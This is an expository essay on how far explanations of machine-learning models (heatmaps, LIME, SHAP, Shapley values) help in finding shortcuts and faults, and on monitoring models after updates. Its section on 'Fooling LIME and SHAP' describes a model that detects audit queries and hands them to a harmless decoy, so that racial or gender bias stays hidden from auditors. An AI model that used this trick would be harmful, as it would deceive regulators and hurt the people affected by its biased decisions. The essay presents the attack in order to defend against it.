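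Lapuschkin and colleagues go too far when they take the fact that the tag went unnoticed for a decade as clear evidence that analysing a model from observations of its behaviour "does not work". Anyone who had covered up each corner of the horse pictures in turn would have found the tag, and some attribution methods work in much this way. But nobody had a reason to do this to a classifier with a good score until a heatmap of a single picture provided one.

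The same study includes a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that it controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid a penalty. On a real pinball table, this would probably end the game. The researchers concede that an observer could work this out without heatmaps, but would have to watch many more games.

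### X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). They used 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from one American hospital and 408 X-rays of patients with it from scientific articles and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

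On new X-rays from the same sources, the networks had an AUC above 0.99. On X-rays from Valencia in Spain, they lost about half of their advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues then reversed the experiment by training networks on the Spanish X-rays. These networks also scored above 0.99 on new X-rays from Spain but did much worse on the original collection, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. In both directions, the AUC on the other collection was between 0.70 and 0.76.

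External testing therefore exposed this fault first, and explanations helped the researchers find its cause. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, arrows and the letters radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a pair of networks to alter X-rays so that negative ones looked positive and positive ones looked negative. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often changed the side markers and the edges of the image too.

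The researchers again checked this by editing the images. In one example, they put the side marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, and the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the output more than the marker did.

A good result at another hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at hospitals they were not trained on. If men had COVID-19 more often than women at both hospitals, a network could base its diagnosis partly on sex and still score well at the second. It might fail at a third hospital where the proportions differ.

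DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external testing alone may be insufficient, and that explanation should be required before such models are used on patients. Their experiments support the warning about external testing, but the proposed requirement is more debatable, because external testing caught the failure and the explanations needed a lot of human work. Janizek says in an article by their university department, the Allen School (2021), that such a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only after looking at many. However, developers can't tell from a drop in AUC what to repair. Once they know about the side markers, they can crop them out or collect images that all have the same kind.

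Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each respond to one type of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate positive X-rays from negative ones better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. It applies behavioural testing to a dataset and uses no explanations, but someone has to think of each shortcut first. Adding data doesn't necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), which names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable models a year into the pandemic.

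### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

These well-known cases are successes, so they don't show how often people look at explanations and notice nothing. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who has to decide whether a finished network is sound. The network detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag, which the engineer knows nothing about.

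The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what the explanations should reveal. In one experiment, networks estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and every training image of a child before puberty had a hospital tag. Other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a slightly blurred background. To test whether a network relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had placed in other categories and counted how often its answer changed to the category linked with the shortcut. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and clean if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. They then applied four feature attribution methods, as well as the concept method TCAV and influence functions, which rank training examples.

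The attribution methods did highlight the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at images that contained it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes, but only if the user tested for them. Its scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as particular bones in the hand, did not reveal the fault.

The attribution methods also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For pictures of dogs with a tag added, the average similarity ranged across methods from 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty networks and from 0.73 to 0.81 for clean ones. The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network didn't rely on it. An assessor who rejected every network whose heatmaps highlighted the tag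 would therefore reject clean networks too.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
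|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who received no warning, because they never clearly rejected a faulty model. Even with a warning, only people who saw concept scores clearly rejected one. However, among people who received no warning, those who saw a heatmap or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the clean one, while those who saw no explanation rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but a median rating of 3 for the faulty model would not stop anyone from deploying it.

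In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the study's similarity measures are hard to interpret and don't allow comparisons between types of explanation. They replaced the human reader with a second model. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained the second model to tell the explanations of 70 faulty networks from those of 70 clean ones, and tested it on the remaining 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

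| Planted shortcut | Heatmaps | Influential training examples | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 72% | 80% | 74% |

The explanations clearly contain information about the fault. Some of it is present even in explanations of pictures without the shortcut, which may be the only ones an unsuspecting engineer looks at. But Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see this information. Their second model also had an advantage over the engineer, because it had been trained on 70 networks with exactly this fault. The experiment shows that a suitable reader could learn to spot a known type of fault, which is useful, but it doesn't show how anyone would spot a type nobody has seen before.

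These detection rates also imply many false alarms. Suppose a reader of explanations is right 80% of the time for both faulty and clean networks, and that one network in ten is faulty. Out of 1,000 networks, the reader flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 180 of the 900 clean ones, so only 31% of the flagged networks have the fault. Of the 740 unflagged networks, 20 are faulty, so the chance of a fault in an unflagged network is 2.7%, compared with 10% before the explanations were read. This reduction is useful, but it falls far short of showing that the fault is absent. The calculation also covers only a single, known type of shortcut.

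Flagged networks are much easier to deal with, because the assessor can test an alarm about a particular feature directly, by adding or removing the tag and seeing whether the answer changes. For the 180 clean networks, it wouldn't. No comparable test can confirm a clean explanation, because the assessor would have to try removing every feature that might matter, including ones nobody has thought of. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) want explanations to play a role in certification, but in *Explainable AI* they also warn that post-hoc accounts can create "a false sense of understanding" and need rigorous validation themselves.

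### Letting explanations choose the next test

People overlook faults partly because they can inspect only a few explanations. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a partly automatic method called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It computes a heatmap for every picture in a category and groups similar heatmaps together. A person then needs to examine only a few examples from each group.

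SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures. In one group, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, the hurdles at a riding competition. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. Someone who examined a few heatmaps at random might have seen only riders and hurdles.

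SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network, which had looked sound compared with the Fisher vector classifier. The network accepts only square pictures, so the developers had padded other pictures by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes, this border was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the border. When the researchers filled the border differently, the network's output changed considerably. They had missed this fault when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand, so an assessor who relied on that inspection would have approved the network.

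Engineers have adapted this grouping technique to debugging. HUDD, a tool from researchers at the University of Luxembourg, takes the images that a network got wrong in testing and groups them by heatmaps of the network's internal units, so that errors with a similar cause should end up together. An engineer might see that one group consists of faces turned far to the side, and HUDD then selects more images like these for retraining. A successor, SEDE, uses a simulator to generate new images that resemble each group and describes their shared features as ranges of simulator settings, such as head angle. Testers can then generate as many more cases as they like within those ranges.

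These tools can turn one error into a family of tests, but they need errors to start from. If the test images contain no faces turned to the side, the tools will have no errors on such faces to group. Like adaptive stress testing, they also do not estimate the network's failure rate in use.

ThirdEye uses heatmaps to monitor a simulated self-driving car as it drives. It is based on the idea that an unusual heatmap may mean the driving network has met conditions it can't handle, such as heavy rain. The tool converts each heatmap into a score and raises an alarm when the score is too far from those seen in normal driving. In a test programme, these alarms can direct engineers to near-crashes that a count of crashes would miss. Their usefulness depends heavily on the false alarm rate. A monitor that checked once a second and was wrong in 1% of safe seconds would raise 36 false alarms in an hour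 of safe driving.

Eris and Wagner (2025), in *Revolutionizing Validation and Verification*, propose using written explanations to guide the testing of automated cars. Engineers may spend hours or days searching log files to find out why a car swerved. The proposed tool would report a likely cause, for example that the car braked late because it had misclassified an object detected by its laser sensor and had relied on that sensor over the camera. Eris and Wagner have not yet measured whether this saves time. Engineers could easily check the report in this example by replaying the scene in the simulator with the object classified correctly and seeing whether the car brakes in time.

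## How often are explanations wrong about the model?

Engineers can check why a simulated car braked late by replaying one scene, but a ranking of the extubation network's inputs is harder to check. If the network also received each patient's bed number and the ranking put it first, a clinician who saw only the ranking couldn't tell whether the network had learned to rely on an irrelevant input or the ranking was wrong. It would be more dangerous if the network relied on the bed number but the ranking put sedation and the oxygen setting first, because the clinician would have no reason to look further.

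Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model, whereas plausibility is how sensible the explanation seems to people. A faithful explanation of a bad model should look bad, so an assessor who prefers sensible-looking explanations will tend to miss faults.

Measuring faithfulness directly requires knowing the model's true reasons, and anyone who knew them wouldn't need the explanation. One substitute is to delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. But a chest X-ray with a black square in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, and that alone may change the output. Another method, Remove and Retrain, trains the model again without those inputs. This avoids the unfamiliar images, but the retrained model is no longer the one being assessed. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) add in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable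 Machine Learning* that people often use explanations without access to the underlying model, so they couldn't retrain it.

There is therefore no general error rate for explanations. Researchers have instead looked for cases where they know at least part of the right answer.

### Heatmaps of ruined networks

A faithful explanation of a network's output should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input. At each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original. The process took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network that recognises objects in photographs.

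The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. GradCAM highlights regions of a picture using the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on its way back through the network, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. Their heatmaps did not change however much of the network the researchers had ruined.

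In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise the digit.

These heatmaps look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in a picture without using a network. People who see a bird's outline light up will readily believe that the network recognised the bird.

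The bird remained visible in the integrated gradients heatmaps after several steps, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, almost immediately lost any relation to the original signs. The image stays visible because the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black background always scores zero, whatever the network has learned.

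If an explanation method fails this test, that is a good reason not to use it to find faults, but a pass proves much less because a method that produced random noise would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier and finds that its heatmaps change greatly when the parameters are randomised. This shows that the heatmaps depend on what the classifier learned, but they could still misrepresent it.

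The verdict on a method can also depend on the test images. An ordinary photograph often has one main object, so the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Only one object determines each network's label, so it is known which object the heatmap should highlight. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its heatmaps clearly differed from those of a random network. A method can therefore be adequate for one question even if it is useless for another. However, an assessor usually wants to know more than which of two objects matters.

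### A racist model with a harmless explanation

The networks in these tests were not built to deceive anyone. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a supplier who wants to hide a model's bias from customers and regulators, who can run the model but not look inside it.

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on altered copies of the record. These copies are often unrealistic. LIME, for example, adds random noise to each value, which can produce a defendant with 2.7 previous offences. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell altered records from real ones, and used it to switch between two models. Real records went to a model that predicted high risk for every African American defendant and low risk for everyone else, while altered records went to a harmless model that used only an invented input unrelated to race. The explanations therefore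 described the harmless model, even though the biased one made the decisions.

They repeated this with data on crime in American communities and with data on German loan applicants, where the biased model used gender. The table shows how often the race or gender input no longer ranked first in the explanation when the harmless model used a single input. The last column shows how often the disguised model still gave the biased model's answer on real records in the SHAP version of the attack, which it always did in the LIME version.

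| Data | Bias hidden from LIME | Bias hidden from SHAP | Same answers as the biased model (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. When the harmless model used two invented inputs instead of one, the attack removed race from first place for only 67% of defendants. SHAP's scores have to add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread them over several inputs. An attack designed for LIME also failed against SHAP, so a supplier would have to know or guess which method the assessor will use.

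*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack, but a much simpler check would also expose the biased model. An assessor could run the model on real records and compare its predictions by race. In the LIME version, the model would rate every African American defendant, and nobody else, as high risk. This ordinary behavioural test succeeds where the explanations fail because it uses the inputs that the model receives in practice.

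An honest supplier can run into a milder form of the same problem. A network's training data contains no defendants with 2.7 previous offences, so the network's outputs for them may be erratic, and LIME bases its explanation on those outputs.

### Different methods, different rankings

If two explanation methods rank the inputs differently for the same prediction, an assessor needs to know which ranking to trust. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted.

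The researchers then measured the conflict for six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two methods rank in the same position. If one method's top three are age, offences and sex, and another's are age, sex and offences, only age is in the same position, so the rank agreement is one third.

For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of explanation methods. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so inputs that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Results varied most for images. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement) when they scored whole regions of a picture. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad,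 which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things, not because either is wrong. Suppose a risk score adds two points for each previous offence and one point for each month in jail, and a defendant has one offence and ten months in jail. The gradient ranks offences first, because one more offence would add two points and one more month only one. Multiplying the gradient by the input ranks jail time first, because jail time contributed ten of the defendant's twelve points. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

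People rarely resolve such conflicts by asking which question they want to answer. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7% of those that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how new it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 relied on personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

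Choosing an explanation by intuition is especially harmful in an assessment. A clinician who picks the ranking that makes the most medical sense will conclude that the network's reasoning is medically sound, whether or not it is.

Agreement between explanation methods isn't strong evidence either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows that developers can train a model to make these methods agree about it more often, so an assessor can't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

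### Why a score may not predict the model's response

Assessors often want to know how the output would respond if one input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can't be relied on for this. These methods share the properties of completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a baseline (or its average output over several baseline cases). Linearity means that when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own effect.

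An invented example shows why these properties cause trouble. Two models predict the need for ventilation from the oxygen setting alone. The baseline is 21% oxygen, as in ordinary air, and the patient's setting is 50%.

| Oxygen setting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| 50% (the patient) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.4 |

The scores for each model must add up to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The other inputs have no effect and score zero, so oxygen scores 0.2 in both models. But if staff lower the setting to 40%, model A's output falls and model B's rises. A clinician who knows only the score of 0.2 can't tell whether the output will rise or fall.

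Suppose the clinician always takes a score of 0.2 to mean that the output rises with oxygen near the patient's setting. This is right for A and wrong for B. If the clinician instead answers "rises" at random 70% of the time, the answer is right 70% of the time for A and 30% for B. Whatever the rule, the two success rates add up to 100%, as they would if the clinician guessed without seeing the score.

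Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for any two kinds of behaviour near the patient's values. The proof requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way further off, where the baseline lies. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but purely linear models are not, and for them the scores give the right answer.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores may be more reliable for networks trained on real data. To look beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for one very simple family of curves, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the curves, on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets and compared the scores with the effect of varying one input by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether raising the input would raise the output, and whether the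 output was unusually sensitive to that input.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, because they describe the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. This is limited evidence against heatmaps, because the researchers asked about single pixels and people usually read a heatmap by region. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some theoretical support for scoring groups of inputs. It proves that scores for separate inputs can't represent even some very simple functions in which inputs act together, but that scores for groups can.

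Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to run the model many times. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and an assessor wants to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can ever change the output by more than 1%. Their formula for the chance of detecting this with n random changes is 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ, so five runs give a 92% chance. This is random testing, so the formula has the same form as the zero-failure bound. They calculate that for ten pixels that may change together, such as those in a hospital's tag, about 20,000 runs give a chance above 90%. By the same arithmetic, 20 pixels would need about 200 million runs.

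For a narrow question about a few inputs, a behavioural test is more reliable than these explanations and may be practical. Testing quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, and the assessor still has to decide which inputs to test.

### When Shapley scores put the wrong input first

SHAP's scores have a particularly good theoretical reputation because they follow a rule that Lloyd Shapley derived from a few reasonable principles in the 1950s. In practice SHAP only estimates these scores, so bad results could be due to estimation error. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that exact scores can also mislead. They call an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, a kind of formal explanation that verifiers can prove. An irrelevant input belongs to none, so nobody needs to know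 its value to be sure of the output.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with only two inputs in which SHAP scores rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. The version below uses rescaled numbers and names the inputs after the ventilator task.

| | Low oxygen setting | High oxygen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Not sedated | 0.0 | 0.8 |
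| Sedated | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For a sedated patient with a high oxygen setting, the model outputs 0.6. Sedation alone guarantees this output whatever the oxygen setting, so sedation is relevant and the oxygen setting is irrelevant.

To calculate the scores, we start from the average of all four outputs, 0.5, and reveal the patient's values one at a time. If we reveal sedation first, the average moves to 0.6, a change of +0.1, and revealing oxygen then changes nothing. If we reveal oxygen first, the average over the two patients with a high oxygen setting is 0.7, a change of +0.2. Revealing sedation then brings it down to 0.6, a change of −0.1. Each input's score is its average change over the two orders, so sedation scores (0.1 − 0.1)/2 = 0 and oxygen scores (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1. Oxygen therefore gets all the credit, even though sedation alone determines this patient's output.

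An irrelevant input can also get the largest score when the output is only yes or no. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples amounts to a device with a master switch and three ordinary switches, whose light comes on when the master and exactly two of the others are on. All four are on, so the light is off. With all three ordinary switches on, the light stays off whatever the position of the master, so the master is irrelevant. Yet the master scores 0.17 and each of the others −0.12, which gives the master the largest score in absolute value. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such examples exist for any number of inputs from four upwards. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives one in a small decision tree, where readers can check the result by reading the tree.

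The master's positive SHAP score is correct as an average over many situations. Across all positions of the other switches, the light is on in 3 of 8 cases when the master is on and in none when it is off. But most of those situations are not the one the user is asking about. As Huang and Marques-Silva point out, the master plays no part in keeping this light off, and nobody would ever need to touch it to turn the light on. The score will therefore mislead a user who wants to know what determined this particular output.

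*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) measures how often Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. Of the 65,536 possible yes/no functions of four inputs, 62% have at least one case where this happens. Across all the functions, it happens in about 10% of cases. Most of these functions are patternless, so the results for models trained on six public datasets are more informative. For those models, the error occurred in 3% to 59% of cases. The SHAP software added further errors, and its ranking matched the ranking by exact Shapley values in only 3.5% of 3,200 cases.

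The researchers who found these failings have also proposed a repair. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley's rule but changes the quantity it divides among the inputs. One version replaces the average output with a value of 1 if knowing a group of inputs guarantees the output, and 0 if it doesn't. In the ventilator example, sedation then correctly scores 1 and oxygen 0. These scores are hard to compute for a large network, because deciding which groups guarantee the output is the same problem that makes large networks hard to verify. The paper identifies types of model for which the calculation is fast, and proposes a small change to the SHAP software that fixes some of the failings with almost no extra computation. *The Explanation Game* (2025) puts corrected scores into practice.

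### What an assessor can require

An assessor should first make the supplier state the question the explanation is meant to answer. A supplier who can't do this for a ranking shouldn't present the ranking as evidence. "Which inputs matter most?" is too vague, because the gradient and SHAP can give different answers that are both correct. "Would the output change if this patient's oxygen setting fell by ten points?" is precise, and staff can answer it by running the model. "Which readings guarantee this output?" needs a formal explanation.

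The assessor also needs to know how accurate the method is in cases where the right answer to that question is known. For the extubation network, developers could add a meaningless input such as the bed number, change the training labels so that the bed number determines them, retrain, and check whether the method ranks the bed number first. They would also need control networks that receive the bed number but don't use it, because a method that always highlights the bed number would find every planted fault and still be useless. Two-object pictures and the planted hospital tags that exposed so many false alarms serve the same purpose for image networks. Success shows only that the method can find this type of reason in this type of model, so the planted faults should resemble the ones that would do harm.

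Repeating the explanation under slightly different conditions takes little effort and can reveal that it is unreliable. LIME and SHAP choose their altered records partly at random, so Krishna and colleagues increased the number of records until the scores stopped changing noticeably. LIME needed 3,000 records on the COMPAS data. The assessor can also make a tiny change to the input that leaves the output the same. Slack and colleagues cite experiments in which changes too small for people to see could alter a heatmap in almost any way the experimenters chose. The baseline needs checking too, since Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients often did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one of minimum values, and that nobody could tell in advance which would suit a given task. An explanation can pass all these checks and still be wrong, like the heatmaps that stayed the same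 after the networks were ruined.

Suppliers benefit from presenting the explanation that makes their model look best, and they can usually find a flattering one because there are so many methods and settings to choose from. Suppose each of six methods has a 20% chance of making a faulty model look harmless. If their results were independent, a supplier who tried all six would have a 74% chance of finding at least one flattering explanation. Results from real methods are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

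The assessor can prevent this by fixing the method, baseline and settings before anyone sees the results, or by requiring the results of every method the supplier tried. Slack's attack shows that a supplier who knows the method in advance can build a model to fool it. The assessor could therefore keep the choice of method secret until the supplier has handed over the final model, and then run the explanations independently. Access to the code would also help, because a detector that diverts altered records to a second model is much easier to find by reading the program than by querying it.

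## What happens to the evidence when the system changes?

Suppose an assessor has checked the extubation network's explanations in all these ways, and a hospital has put the network into use. A year later, the developer retrains it after adding several hundred recent patients to the training data. The new version takes the same 25 inputs and serves the same purpose, but nearly all of its parameters are slightly different. Most of the assessor's evidence now describes the old version, which nobody will use any more.

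### One network, two versions

The old test results apply only to the old version. The test cases are still useful, because the patient records and correct answers don't depend on the system's version. The assessor can run the new version on them, provided the developer hasn't trained it on them and they still resemble the hospital's patients.

The old explanations are also out of date, but recomputing them takes little computing time. If sedation again ranks first and the oxygen setting second, that is only weak reassurance, because two networks can give an input the same importance score and respond in opposite ways when its value changes.

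A proof about the old network does not apply to the new one, however small the changes, because each step used the old parameters. Suppose the developer had proved that the network always outputs "continue ventilation" when three readings have the values recorded for one patient. The verifier has to prove this again with the new parameters. If it finds a counterexample, the developer learns which guarantee the update has broken. The clinicians' judgement that every patient with those three values should stay on the ventilator still holds, because it does not depend on the network.

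Readable models lose much less of their test evidence when they change. Suppose the developer of the invented decision tree for the ventilator task lowers its oxygen threshold from 50% to 45%. The output changes, from extubation to continued ventilation, only for patients who are not heavily sedated and whose setting is above 45% but no higher than 50%. The old test results for all other patients still count. Here an explanation does extend old tests to a new version, because people can see from the tree which cases the update can't affect, which they usually can't do when a network is retrained.

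Measuring overall accuracy again after the system changes can miss that it now makes errors on different patients, because the total number of errors may stay the same. The numbers below are invented.

| Patients | Number | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without lung disease | 900 | 30 (3.3%) | 10 (1.1%) |
| With lung disease | 100 | 20 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

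Both versions are 95% accurate, but the new one is wrong twice as often for patients with lung disease. An assessor could find this by comparing the subgroups or, if they hadn't thought of lung disease, by running both versions on the same patients and looking at the cases where they disagree. The update corrected at least 20 errors and introduced at least 20, so at least 40 outputs must differ. If exactly 40 differ, clinicians have to review only those cases, and they will notice that all the new errors are in patients with lung disease.

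Comparing versions can also make old test results useful for the new version. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the old error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement is easy because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the versions agree on 2,995 randomly chosen patients in a row, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than 1 in 1,000. Retrained networks may well disagree more often than that. In the table, the versions disagree on 4% of patients, so the bound is 9%, although the new version's true error rate is still 5%.

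### Monitoring explanations

Once the new version is in use, the hospital can't count all of its errors, because some of the correct answers are never known and the rest are known only after a delay. Staff soon find out whether a patient who came off the ventilator needs the tube back, but not whether a patient who stayed on it could have managed without it.

Even complete answers take time to accumulate. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm if at least 15 of 180 outputs turn out to be wrong. The chance of a false alarm is about 4% if the error rate is still 5%, and the chance of detecting a doubling to 10% is 81%. At ten known outcomes a week, collecting 180 takes 18 weeks.

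Feature attributions are available at once, because computing them requires only the model and its inputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current practice, includes changes in attributions among the signals that engineers monitor. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, set out a procedure for data in tables. Applied to the extubation network, it would work like this:

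1. Engineers choose a reference set of patients whom the developer did not use for training, and compute SHAP scores for each. Every patient now has 25 scores, one per input.
2. They compute the same scores for recent patients.
3. They mix the two sets and train a second, simple model on half of the patients to tell from the scores alone which set a patient came from.
4. They measure the second model's AUC on the other half. A value near 0.5 means that the scores have not detectably changed. A value well above 0.5 raises an alarm.
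5. The weights of the second model then indicate which inputs' scores have changed.

Engineers can compare two versions of the network by computing scores for the same patients with each. Any difference in the scores then comes from the network, not the patients.

Mougan and colleagues compared this with monitoring inputs and outputs, using artificial data in which they controlled what changed.

| Change in the data | Testing each input separately | Testing the outputs | Testing the SHAP scores |
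|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs that the model multiplies become correlated | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| An input that the model ignores rises by 1 | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two inputs that the model adds swap their ranges | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

In the top row, each input keeps the same distribution and only the relationship between the inputs changes. Engineers who check inputs one at a time miss this change, but a test of all the inputs together detects it. The middle row is the best argument for monitoring explanations, because a change that the model ignores can't affect its predictions and doesn't need an alarm.

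In the bottom row, one input ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and then the ranges swap. The sum of the inputs has the same distribution as before, so the outputs look normal, but one input's average SHAP score rises by 1 and the other's falls by 1. Mougan and colleagues use this example to show that attributions are more informative than outputs. SHAP scores always add up to the output minus the average output, so the outputs can't shift unless the scores do.

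The extra alarm may not be useful. In the version of this example in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), the correct answers also remain the sum of the two inputs. The model is therefore as accurate as before, and the alarm is false for anyone concerned with accuracy.

Mougan and colleagues also tried the method on census data. They trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes, and applied it to every state in 2018. The scores changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status was the main source of the change. From this, an engineer would know where to start looking, but not whether the predictions for Puerto Rico were any worse.

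### Missed changes and false alarms

More recent experiments have been less favourable. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained two types of tree-based model on several datasets and then added random noise to the test data. They checked whether SHAP still ranked the same inputs highest on average, and in the same order. On one artificial dataset, a random forest's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but the top five inputs kept their places. On a survey of household spending, by contrast, another random forest's AUC hardly moved from 0.87, but only one of the top three inputs kept its place.

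This is consistent with the mathematical argument of Mougan and colleagues, because a ranking of averages discards most of the information in the scores. Every score could halve without changing the ranking. The result is mainly a warning against the simplest kind of explanation monitoring, in which staff look at a chart of the most important inputs and conclude that nothing has changed.

Zafar and colleagues also added noise to age and race in the COMPAS data and compared a protected group with a privileged one. A false positive here is a person the model wrongly predicts will be arrested again.

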